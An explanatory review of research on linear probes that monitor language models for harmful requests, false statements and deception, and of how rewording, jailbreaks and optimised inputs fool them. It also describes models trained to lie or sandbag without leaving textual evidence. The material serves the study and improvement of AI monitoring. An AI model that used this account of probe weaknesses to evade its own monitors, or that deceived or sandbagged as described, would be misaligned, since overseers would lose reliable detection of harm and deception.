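# Adversarial inputs that fool linear probes for harmfulness and truthfulness

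## What a linear probe is and what counts as fooling it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers train probes to flag harmful requests, false statements and deceptive answers. Probes take little compute to run, because the model has already produced the numbers they need, and they may detect something that the model's written answer leaves out. But they go wrong when someone rewords a request without changing what is being requested, or a statement without changing whether it is true, and the score changes anyway. Researchers have several competing explanations. Which one is right matters if a developer wants to train a model on a probe's score, because the model might learn to raise the score without gaining the property.

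### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 entries. The model mixes information from earlier tokens into the activations of later ones, so the activation at a full stop can reflect the whole sentence before it.

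To build a probe, a researcher collects examples with known labels (say 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones), runs them through the model, and records the activation h at a chosen layer and token. The probe then gives each activation the score

w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Take a toy activation with three entries, h = (2, −1, 3), weights w = (0.5, 1, 0.2) and b = −0.4. The score is 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Anything above a chosen threshold counts as harmful. In geometrical terms w is an arrow in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h reaches along it.

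Fitting the probe means choosing w and b. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and picks the values that make the known labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference-of-means method sets w, without optimisation, to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explained why the two methods can give different directions. If another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to avoid the interference, while the difference of means does not.

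The researcher also has to choose which tokens the probe reads and how to combine them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared using the last token, averaging over tokens and a learned weighting, and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data. Averaging can miss a lie that takes up only part of a reply. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) averaged a deception score over every token of a reply. In one test case, the model plays a student who blames a late assignment on an invented family emergency. The probe scored the lie as deceptive but the apology around it as honest, so the average fell just below the alarm threshold.

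### Where the probes came from

The method began with image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network and measured how well it predicted the class of the picture. They compared probes to thermometers because probes measure a network without influencing it, though this is no longer true when a probe supplies a reward in training. In the image model ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, so the error fell because the network had rearranged the information to let a flat boundary separate the classes. A linear probe measures how well such a boundary can separate the classes at a given layer.

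Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied the idea to truth. They recorded activations while two language models processed true and false sentences on six topics, then trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe. Marks and Tegmark then showed that linear probes could tell true from false for simple statements, using the activation at the sentence's final punctuation mark. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, a probe trained only on number comparisons distinguished true Spanish translations from false ones with over 95% accuracy.

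*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to suggest one reason a model might develop such a direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, telling true from false helps the model predict what comes next. Harmfulness probes are built the same way, but the labels mark whether requests or the model's answers are harmful.

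### When a probe has been fooled

A property-preserving change is an edit to the text that doesn't change the property the probe should track. For example, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is still false when rewritten as "Denver is a Vietnamese city". Adding "not" to the sentence is a tiny edit, but it doesn't preserve the property because it makes the sentence true, so a truth probe's output should change.

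Whether an input fools a probe depends on which of three easily confused things the probe should track: the fact itself (what the user intends, or whether the statement is true), the model's interpretation of that fact, or the model's response. An edit to the input can change any one of these without changing the others.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They found a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and a different one for refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed formatting that follows the instruction. To test whether the two directions have different effects, they appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, then pushed the activations along one direction or the other. Pushing along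 the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about a harmless instruction from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No".

They also found that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A harmfulness probe whose score stays high on such a prompt is correct, even though the model complies. If the probe had actually learned to predict refusal, its score would drop, correctly predicting compliance but misleading anyone who used it to detect harm. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that separating harmful from harmless intent is not enough to show that a score predicts which jailbreaks succeed.

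This problem is harder for truthfulness probes. Marks and Tegmark used "truth" to mean the factual truth of a plain statement. A sincere mistake is false in that sense, but it is not a lie, so a probe for lies should not flag it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran into this problem in a test where an auditor asks an AI agent about its past conduct. The agent, a Llama model, mentioned a questionable task only about half the time. Their probe ranked the omissions above the disclosures fairly well, with an AUC (a measure explained below) of 0.872. But when they read the model's reasoning, they found no evidence of intentional deception; the model seemed not to have noticed that the task was questionable. Counting a deception probe's errors on that set requires first deciding which replies were deceptive, and they left the set out of their main results.

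A probe can also be fooled into flagging harmless inputs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports probes that flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### How far the score can move

Suppose an edit turns the activation h by an angle θ and leaves its length R the same. The tip of the arrow moves in a straight line by 2R·sin(θ/2). The constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the score changes by w times that displacement, and a product of this kind can never exceed the product of the two lengths. The largest possible change is therefore

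|w|·2R·sin(θ/2)

With |w| = 1 and R = 10, a 5° turn changes the score by at most 0.87, and a 25° turn by at most 4.3.

The score moves that far only if the displacement points straight along w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement almost never does, and its component along w is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length. A random displacement as large as the one from the 5° turn therefore shifts the score by about 0.014, and one as large as that from the 25° turn shifts it by about 0.07. A harmful request that scores 0.5 above the threshold would stay well above it after either shift. A 5° turn along w might push the request below the threshold, because it moves the score about thirteen times as far as the random 25° turn.

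Real edits don't move a sentence's activations in a random direction, but an editor can't choose the direction freely either, because the model determines where the reworded sentence lands. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary slips such as typing errors happen to push along w. A large rotation, however, does not by itself prove that a probe is broken. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied harmfulness probes trained on base models to models derived from them. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by as much as 35°, yet the probes ranked requests about as well as before. This is less surprising given that a vector rotated by 35° still has cos 35°, or 82%, of its length along the old direction.

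### Ranking well and still missing things

Most papers report a probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't require a threshold. A working monitor does need a threshold, and a low one causes many false alarms. If 1% of harmless requests trigger an alarm, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day gets 10,000 false alarms. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is a more practical measure. It is the share of positives the probe catches when the threshold is set so that a fixed share of negatives, often 1%, trigger alarms.

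A probe's AUC can stay high while its detection rate at a low false-alarm rate drops sharply. Suppose a probe scores each of 100 harmful requests above all of 100 harmless ones. Its AUC is 1, and it can catch every harmful request with no false alarms. Someone then rewords three of the harmless requests to sound alarming, which raises their scores above those of 60 harmful ones. This puts 180 of the 10,000 possible pairs in the wrong order, so the AUC falls only to 0.982. But a threshold that flags at most one harmless request must now be above the scores of two of those three, and only 40 harmful requests score high enough to be flagged, so detection falls from 100% to 40%.

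Privacy researchers had met this problem earlier, in attacks that try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) called for reporting detection at very low false-alarm rates, and gave the example of an attack that detects nothing at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) quotes a passage that attributes part of the problem to AUC giving much of its weight to false-alarm rates above 50%, which are useless in practice.

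Activation monitors show the same gap. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that used activations alongside outwardly observable signals reached an AUC of 0.957 on one dataset but caught 64% of positives with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and detection of 95% to 99% at a 1% false-alarm rate. When they read the activation two layers later, detection on both of their insider-trading datasets fell to nearly zero, although the probe still distinguished deceptive from honest answers reasonably well.

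Their 1% was also measured only on replies to everyday queries that have nothing to do with deception. Honest replies in scenarios that encouraged lying often scored above the same threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes the general problem that a threshold tuned on a clean set of benign instructions may give quite a different false-alarm rate on real users' prompts.

A fixed threshold can fail even when the ranking is untouched. If a change of style lowers every score by the same amount, the AUC does not move at all, and harmful requests may still slip under the line. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* held harmful intent fixed and varied the wording, and found that the ranking suffered less than the frozen decision rule did. (It measured the rule by F1, which combines the share of positives caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

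### Testing the old probe and fitting a new one

In a transfer test, a researcher trains a probe on ordinary text and applies it, unchanged, to altered text or an altered model. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an honesty direction fitted on one set of questions had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording and 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, across five models. A monitor using that direction would be close to useless on reworded questions.

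The test does not show why the probe failed. The probe may have relied on the phrasing, the model may represent honesty differently under the new phrasing, or the information may be gone. A refit test helps check the last possibility. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered text or model and tests it on held-out examples. If the new probe works where the old one failed, the information is still linearly readable, but along a different direction from the old w. If both fail, the model may have lost the information, or it may hold it at another token or in a form no linear probe can read. Held-out examples are essential because a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training examples can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

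*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran both tests on models after further training on harmless data. At the last token of the request, both old and new probes kept their full separation between harmful and harmless requests. At the last token of the prompt's fixed formatting, in models whose refusals had weakened, the old probe kept 0.38 of its separation and a new probe kept 0.67. The new probe recovered the part of the loss that came from a change in layout, but not the rest.

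Refitting a probe can also mislead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had a model play a game in which it should tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and lie about it to a rival. Under one version of the instructions, a probe refitted on the ally trials scored an AUC of 0.080 on the rival trials, far worse than guessing. A frozen probe from a different version scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had been perfect on held-out ally trials. The refitted probe had only seen cases where the true answer and the expected answer were the same, so its training data could not distinguish the two. Freezing is not always safer, though. When the model had to work the bit out instead of reading it in the prompt, frozen probes fell as low as 0.282 and refitted ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both, which seems right, and a refit is stronger evidence when its training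 examples include cases where the property is present without the features that usually accompany it, or the reverse.

### Degrees of pressure

A probe's error rate also depends on how much effort goes into causing errors. Accidental variation, such as typing errors, dialect or a paraphrase by a person with no interest in the score, involves no such effort. A writer may also deliberately try to make a harmful request look innocent or a lie look candid, perhaps without knowing that a probe exists. Automated optimisation goes further, using a program that tries many changes, checks the score after each and keeps the ones that help. In the geometry above, accidental edits may point in almost any direction, while a search gradually finds the edits that line up with w.

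*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) gives a rough illustration of the difference, using a probe that classifies whether a prompt looks like a test of the model or like real use. The probe classified 14.8% of the original test prompts as real use, compared with 15.1% after random rewriting and 26.4% after targeted rewriting. Whether the targeted rewrites fooled the probe depends, again, on which property it is meant to detect. The rewritten prompts were still tests, but they may well have looked less like tests, in which case a probe for appearance would have been correct to classify more of them as real use.

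A probe that withstands clever wording can still fail against optimised inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite earlier work by Bailey and colleagues in which probes for harmful output withstood jailbreaks aimed at the model's safety training but failed against prompts that attacked the probes themselves. Testing a probe on a thousand paraphrases doesn't show whether it would withstand prompts optimised against it. Training a model on a probe's score is also automated optimisation, but it changes the model's weights, so it can change the activations for a given text as well as which text the model produces.

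## The case that harmfulness probes learn wording rather than intent

The simplest explanation for a harmfulness probe's mistakes is that it learned the wrong thing from its training data. Researchers usually take harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. The two sets differ in what the users want, but also in vocabulary, length and phrasing, and a probe can separate them by any of these. If it relies on the wording, then rewording a request moves the score. On this view the model itself may represent harmful intent perfectly well. (Whether typing errors and the like disturb the model's own activations is a separate question.)

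### How wording gets into the score

All 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used dataset, end with a full stop, while most instructions in Alpaca, a common source of harmless instructions, have none. A classifier that checked only the last character would separate the two sets almost perfectly. To prevent this, Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, removed the final punctuation before training a probe on the two sets, but differences in phrasing are harder to remove.

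If harmful and harmless training requests also differ in phrasing, a probe can learn the phrasing. Suppose an activation has only two entries, one for harm and one for phrasing, with every harmful training request at (1, 3) and every harmless one at (0, 0). The difference-of-means method gives w = (1, 3), so harmful requests score 1 + 9 = 10, harmless ones score 0, and a threshold of 5 classifies them all correctly. But a harmless request phrased like the harmful set, at (0, 3), scores 9 and is flagged, while a harmful request phrased like the harmless set, at (1, 0), scores 1 and is missed. Testing on held-out requests from the same two datasets would reveal neither error. If the harmless training requests instead matched the harmful ones in phrasing, at (0, 3), w would be (1, 0) and phrasing would not affect the score.

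### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) set out to show in *False Sense of Security* that real probes behave like the first one in this example. They used seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and seven datasets of malicious requests and four of harmless ones. Their probe was a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and it read the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the datasets used in training.

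They then trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca plus one malicious dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, but only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

The fixed threshold alone could explain some of that collapse, but in several cases the probes also ranked some harmless prompts above harmful ones. The probe for the larger Gemma model, trained with ForbiddenQuestions, flagged none of HarmBench but 10% of Dolly. It may have learned to tell questions from commands, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions while the other sets consist mostly of instructions.

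Wang and colleagues also fitted naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short runs of words without using the model's activations. These reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar datasets, mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate the datasets, so a probe's 99% accuracy on them is little evidence that it detects intent, although this doesn't show that the probe uses vocabulary. Their comparison of layers is slightly stronger evidence that it does, because probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already scored 94% to 98% on familiar data.

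In a more direct test, they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in each malicious request with innocuous ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag these rewrites, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the form they had kept from the malicious requests, and the share flagged fell from 64–79% to between 0% and 17%. The paraphrasing moved most of the scores across the threshold, even though the requests were harmless both before and after it.

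The rewrites were a severe test because the probes had trained on the same datasets and a rewrite might differ from its original by only a word or two. Wang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the originals, which can produce odd sentences. But the probes also did badly on natural sentences. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set that includes innocent uses of alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

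When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on two harmful and two harmless datasets. The researchers used the original requests, not the rewrites, but the result suggests that the models had information the probes didn't use. Changing the layer, the type of classifier or the model's chat training made little difference to the failures, and the researchers concluded that superficial pattern-learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm". That conclusion is too strong, because those comparisons all used training sets with the same flaw and can't show whether the probes or the data caused the failures.

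They also plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most, and malicious requests and their harmless rewrites appeared close together. Such a plot can easily fail to show a difference between harmful and harmless requests. Llorente-Saguer found that the direction separating the two was nearly perpendicular (about 82°) to the direction in which harmless requests varied most.

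*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect from deleting the most predictive words, which lowered the probes' AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10. But deleting "explosive" from a request may also remove the harm, so the edit doesn't clearly preserve the property being probed. And a probe that could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones would have an AUC of about 0.5, so the deletions must have pushed the harmful requests' scores below those of the harmless ones.

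### Same words, different intent

If the training data is at fault, training on safe and unsafe requests that share words should produce a better probe. XSTest contains such requests, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, it includes both the Python question and "How can I kill a person?". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* divided these prompts into eight groups, trained probes on seven and tested them on the eighth, so that no probe was tested on alarming words it had been trained on.

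Across four base models, the probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. The probes therefore relied on more than the words themselves, presumably on how the words were used. These were ordinary linear probes, like those that failed for Wang and colleagues, so the result is good evidence that the failure is not inherent to probing.

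The result weakened on prompts from another source. OR-Bench, a benchmark for models that refuse too much, has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe, and 655 that it judged toxic. The probes' AUCs there were 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text-only classifier, and their lead shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20. At their default threshold they flagged:

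| Type of request | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca instructions | 0–3% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 29–42% |
| Toxic requests | 59–81% |

The probes flagged about a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They flagged a larger share of toxic requests, so they were detecting more than dangerous-sounding wording. The threshold transferred poorly between datasets, as one that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The probes were trained on just 450 prompts, so the results test well-designed training data but not broad training data. The OR-Bench labels are also moderation judgements that may sometimes be wrong.

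*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tried matched examples on a related problem, detecting instructions that someone has planted in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or a tool's output. The standard training data let a probe rely on where the text appeared and how it was formatted. Adding harmless examples with the same position and formatting cut the false alarm rate on harmless look-alikes from 95% to 11%, and from 81% to 10% in applications absent from the training data.

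After retraining, the share of plain-text attacks caught at the default threshold in the new applications fell from 89% to 58%, so some of the reduction in false alarms may have come from the probe giving lower scores overall. However, at a threshold set on the training applications, the retrained probe caught 82% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, up from 69%. Matched data clearly changes what a probe responds to, but a developer has to measure missed attacks as well as false alarms to know whether the change is an improvement.

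### When the evidence is not in the text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) makes a similar case about probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias, rather than harmful requests. The model's instructions or written reasoning often revealed the behaviour, and filtering out those tokens lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points. The study also used models trained to show a behaviour without putting it into words. For bias, AUC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, no better than guessing, compared with 0.89.

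Dependence on the text is less of a problem when a probe is meant to detect harmful requests than when it is meant to detect sandbagging. A sandbagging model can hide what it is doing, but a user who wants dangerous instructions has to convey that to the model somehow, so a harmfulness probe is supposed to depend on the text. The objection is that it depends on the wrong parts, such as a technical term or a familiar opening, and ignores what the user is asking for overall.

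### Broader data and better pooling

Several researchers have reported much better results than Wang and colleagues. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on 12 small models, using only 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The test data combined unseen examples from those two sets with HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest's safe prompts, which were also unseen. The mean AUC was 0.982, and the detection rate was about 80% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

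Llorente-Saguer's method differed from Wang and colleagues' in ways that could explain much of the gap. Llorente-Saguer took the highest value of each activation entry across all the prompt's tokens, while Wang and colleagues used only the last token. Llorente-Saguer also set the 1% threshold using the test data, while Wang and colleagues fixed theirs in advance. The harmful datasets all contain short, cleanly formatted requests, so success across them is weak evidence that the method would work on requests in a very different style.

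Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, used a much larger dataset, WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training examples, including many prompts written to get around safeguards. Linear probes on four models had F1 scores of 95 to 98 on examples held out from the training set, but only 83 to 88 on the separate test set. Probes with curved boundaries improved the test scores by at most about 1.5 points. Large and varied data therefore produces a usable probe, but a gap of 10 to 12 points remains between the held-out and test scores, and the linear boundary doesn't seem to be the main reason for it.

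Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed the data and the pooling (how a probe combines its scores across tokens). Their probe monitors conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trained it on synthetic conversations, using activations from every layer. They average its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, which limits the effect of a single alarming word. During training, they give the most weight to the stretches with the highest scores, so the probe can treat the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless.

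Researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. None of these red-teamers' exchanges were used in training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. That was nearly as good as a separate classifier made by fine-tuning another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the averaging and the weighting let more attacks through, as did using fewer layers. But the red-teamers had written their attacks beforehand and could not adapt them to this probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did.

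He, Sel and colleagues (2026) investigated those false alarms in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They point out that the training data already included a lot of harmless material from the relevant sciences, and they blame the pooling, because a training method that emphasises the highest scores lets a few technical terms determine the result. Their method averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. On static red-team data and ordinary chats, this raised the detection rate at 1% false alarms by about 36% relative to strong existing probes.

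But the windows overlap, so one very high-scoring token can still raise all eight. The gains were also much smaller outside weapons-related topics. On general high-stakes conversations, which were about a tenth as long, the new method beat the probe from Cunningham and colleagues by at most 1.1 points on a version of AUC that emphasises low false-alarm rates.

The clearest evidence on pooling comes from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared averaging a linear probe's scores over the whole prompt with taking the highest value of a running average. They also tested a more complex probe that passes the activations through a small neural network, then looks for the highest-scoring window.

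| | Linear, whole-prompt average | Linear, highest running average | Windowed neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% |
| Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmless very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |

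The two linear probes were trained the same way, so the first one's failure on jailbreaks doesn't show that it learned the wrong direction. Averaging had diluted its signal. Using the highest score instead recovered the signal, but also triggered false alarms on three quarters of the harmless security conversations, as one would expect if individual passages score highly for their subject matter. The neural probe avoided most of those false alarms but still missed over 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

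These figures may understate what linear probes can do. On a separate group of datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe got a median AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for an earlier logistic regression. They attribute the gap to a training set-up designed for larger probes. Their attack data was also less demanding than it may sound. The jailbreaks were already public, and in the test they call adaptive red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once, without feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that do adapt.

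### How far this answers the charge

The XSTest result and a cipher experiment refute the strongest version of the charge, that a probe can only learn wording. He and colleagues tested probes on models fine-tuned to communicate in character-level ciphers, and probes trained on the original models still reached an AUC of 0.9885. A list of trigger words would be useless on such text. But the model has to decode the cipher to answer, so a probe could be detecting the decoded subject without detecting what the user wants to do with it.

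A weaker version of the claim still holds, that probes confuse a dangerous subject with a dangerous request. Broad data and better pooling reduced this confusion, but the production probes still mistook harmless questions about science and security for harmful ones. A company filtering requests may be able to tolerate these errors if a second classifier checks whatever the probe flags. They are more serious for anyone who wants to use the score to measure intent.

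The live evidence covers only a complete system. Cunningham and colleagues put a probe in front of a fine-tuned classifier to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the combination and found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. This is some evidence about the probe itself, because a conversation that scored low enough on it would have got through without reaching the second classifier. But the probe's task was easier than it would have been alone, because it could send 5.5% of ordinary traffic for a second check, while the whole system refused only 0.05%.

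Researchers could test this more directly by repeating the rewriting experiments on one of these broadly trained probes, with its threshold fixed in advance. They would need both harmless requests written like harmful ones and harmful requests written like ordinary ones, because a probe can pass the first test just by flagging fewer requests and the second just by flagging more.

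## The case that truth probes learn something that usually accompanies truth

Truth probes, like harmfulness probes, can fail because they learned something that merely accompanies the label in the training data. Vocabulary is less likely to be the problem for truth probes, because a true sentence and a false one can differ by a single name. But a true sentence is usually more probable as the next piece of text than a false one. It is also usually what the model's instructions call for, and what the user or a character in the prompt believes. A probe that learned any of these properties would do well on ordinary statements but fail on true statements that lack the property and false statements that have it.

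### Truth and its neighbours

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) pointed out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can only label sentences whose truth or falsity is beyond dispute. That rules out sentences such as "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining sentences, the true ones are also the ones that are true and commonly believed, the ones that are true and easy to check online, and the ones that scientists accept. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests. Researchers can add sentences that break some of these coincidences, but to break all of them they would need labels that nobody can supply with confidence.

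They also showed that existing probes failed on statements containing the word "not". They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA-30B, a larger model, and trained it on every topic except scientific facts. It classified 81% to 83% of the scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated some of those statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example, its accuracy on the negated versions was only 37% to 41%. A classifier that ignored the "not" would have scored about 18%, so this one seems to have responded to the word, but too weakly.

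When Levinstein and Herrmann trained new classifiers on more data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. The training data contained all the affirmative statements, including the ones whose negations were in the test, plus 550 negated statements about companies.

That result is weaker evidence about linear probes than it seems, because the classifiers, like Azaria and Mitchell's original, were not linear, and the extra negations covered only one topic. Marks and Tegmark's linear probes did far better. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the probes on two LLaMA-2 models classified negated statements about Spanish translations with 96% and 99% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gave the same test to a classifier trained on the wording alone. It scored 50%, no better than guessing, so the linear probes had learned something more general than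 a set of phrases.

The same comparison includes a probe that failed badly. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one is smaller. Accuracy was 7% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on the 70-billion one. The wording-only classifier scored 0%, because any order of two numbers that makes "larger than" true makes "smaller than" false. The smaller model's probe got nearly all the same statements wrong. Jayabahu cites an explanation from Bürger and colleagues, who found that a direction fitted only to affirmative statements mixes truth with a second feature that reverses under negation. They also found that adding negated statements separates the two.

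### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a case where the confusion is exact. In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, the prescribed answer is the secret bit for an ally and its opposite for a rival, which gives four possible situations:

| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
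| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

In the ally trials, the true bit always matches the prescribed answer. A researcher who fits a probe to these trials alone will therefore get the same weights whichever of the two is used as the label. Collecting more ally trials or testing on held-out ones can't distinguish whether the probe tracks the true bit or the prescribed answer, because the two match on those trials as well.

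They part on the rival trials. For truth, the positive examples there are the trials with a true bit of 1. For the prescribed answer, they are the trials with a true bit of 0, because those prescribe the answer 1. Swapping the two groups puts every correctly ordered pair in the wrong order and every wrongly ordered pair in the right one (ties count as half either way). So on rival trials

AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for truth

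A truth AUC of 0.006 and a prescribed-answer AUC of 0.994 therefore describe the same scores. The scores are strongly related to the truth, but in reverse. If the model had erased or hidden the truth, the truth AUC would be about 0.5.

Jayabahu measured an average of 0.006 across three training runs of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The model had learned to play the game through rewards, and it lied to rivals every time. The game also changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe could not succeed by predicting the next letter.

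The remedy was to fit the probe on all four rows of the table, with the true bit as the label throughout. A probe that follows the prescribed answer now gets half its training examples wrong. The refitted probe scored 1.000 on the same rival trials. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's identity could achieve this, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its reverse for rivals. The activations must therefore have held the true bit in some more direct form.

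Jayabahu's mixed training set was also about twice as large as the ally-only one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. A more serious limit is that the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may just have read a copy of it. In another version, an instructed Gemma model had to work the bit out from two quantities and a rule. There the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a calculation, although the model lied less reliably in that version.

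A probe trained on ambiguous labels can still track the truth. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-only probes ranked the true bit fairly well, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In the models where the ally-only probe failed at the last layer, it often identified the truth correctly at earlier layers. A developer who has only honest replies can't tell in advance whether a probe will track the truth.

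Many deception probes have a related weakness, because researchers train them on examples in which the model is told to be honest or deceptive. The labels record the instruction, which may not match what the model does. In one control, Jayabahu inserted replies that made no claim about the bit, and probes still separated the two instructions. A high AUC on such data may mean that the probe detects the instruction to lie.

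### Characters, formats and probable answers

Models also say false things when they play a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models answering either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model gives as an assistant. Judging replies by whether the character was sincere would have produced different labels, but false medical information misleads a user whether or not the character is sincere.

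In the simplest test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so all the false replies came after a character prompt and all the true ones after the assistant prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting which prompt came first. In a harder version, von Klinski and colleagues put both the true and the false replies after the character prompt.

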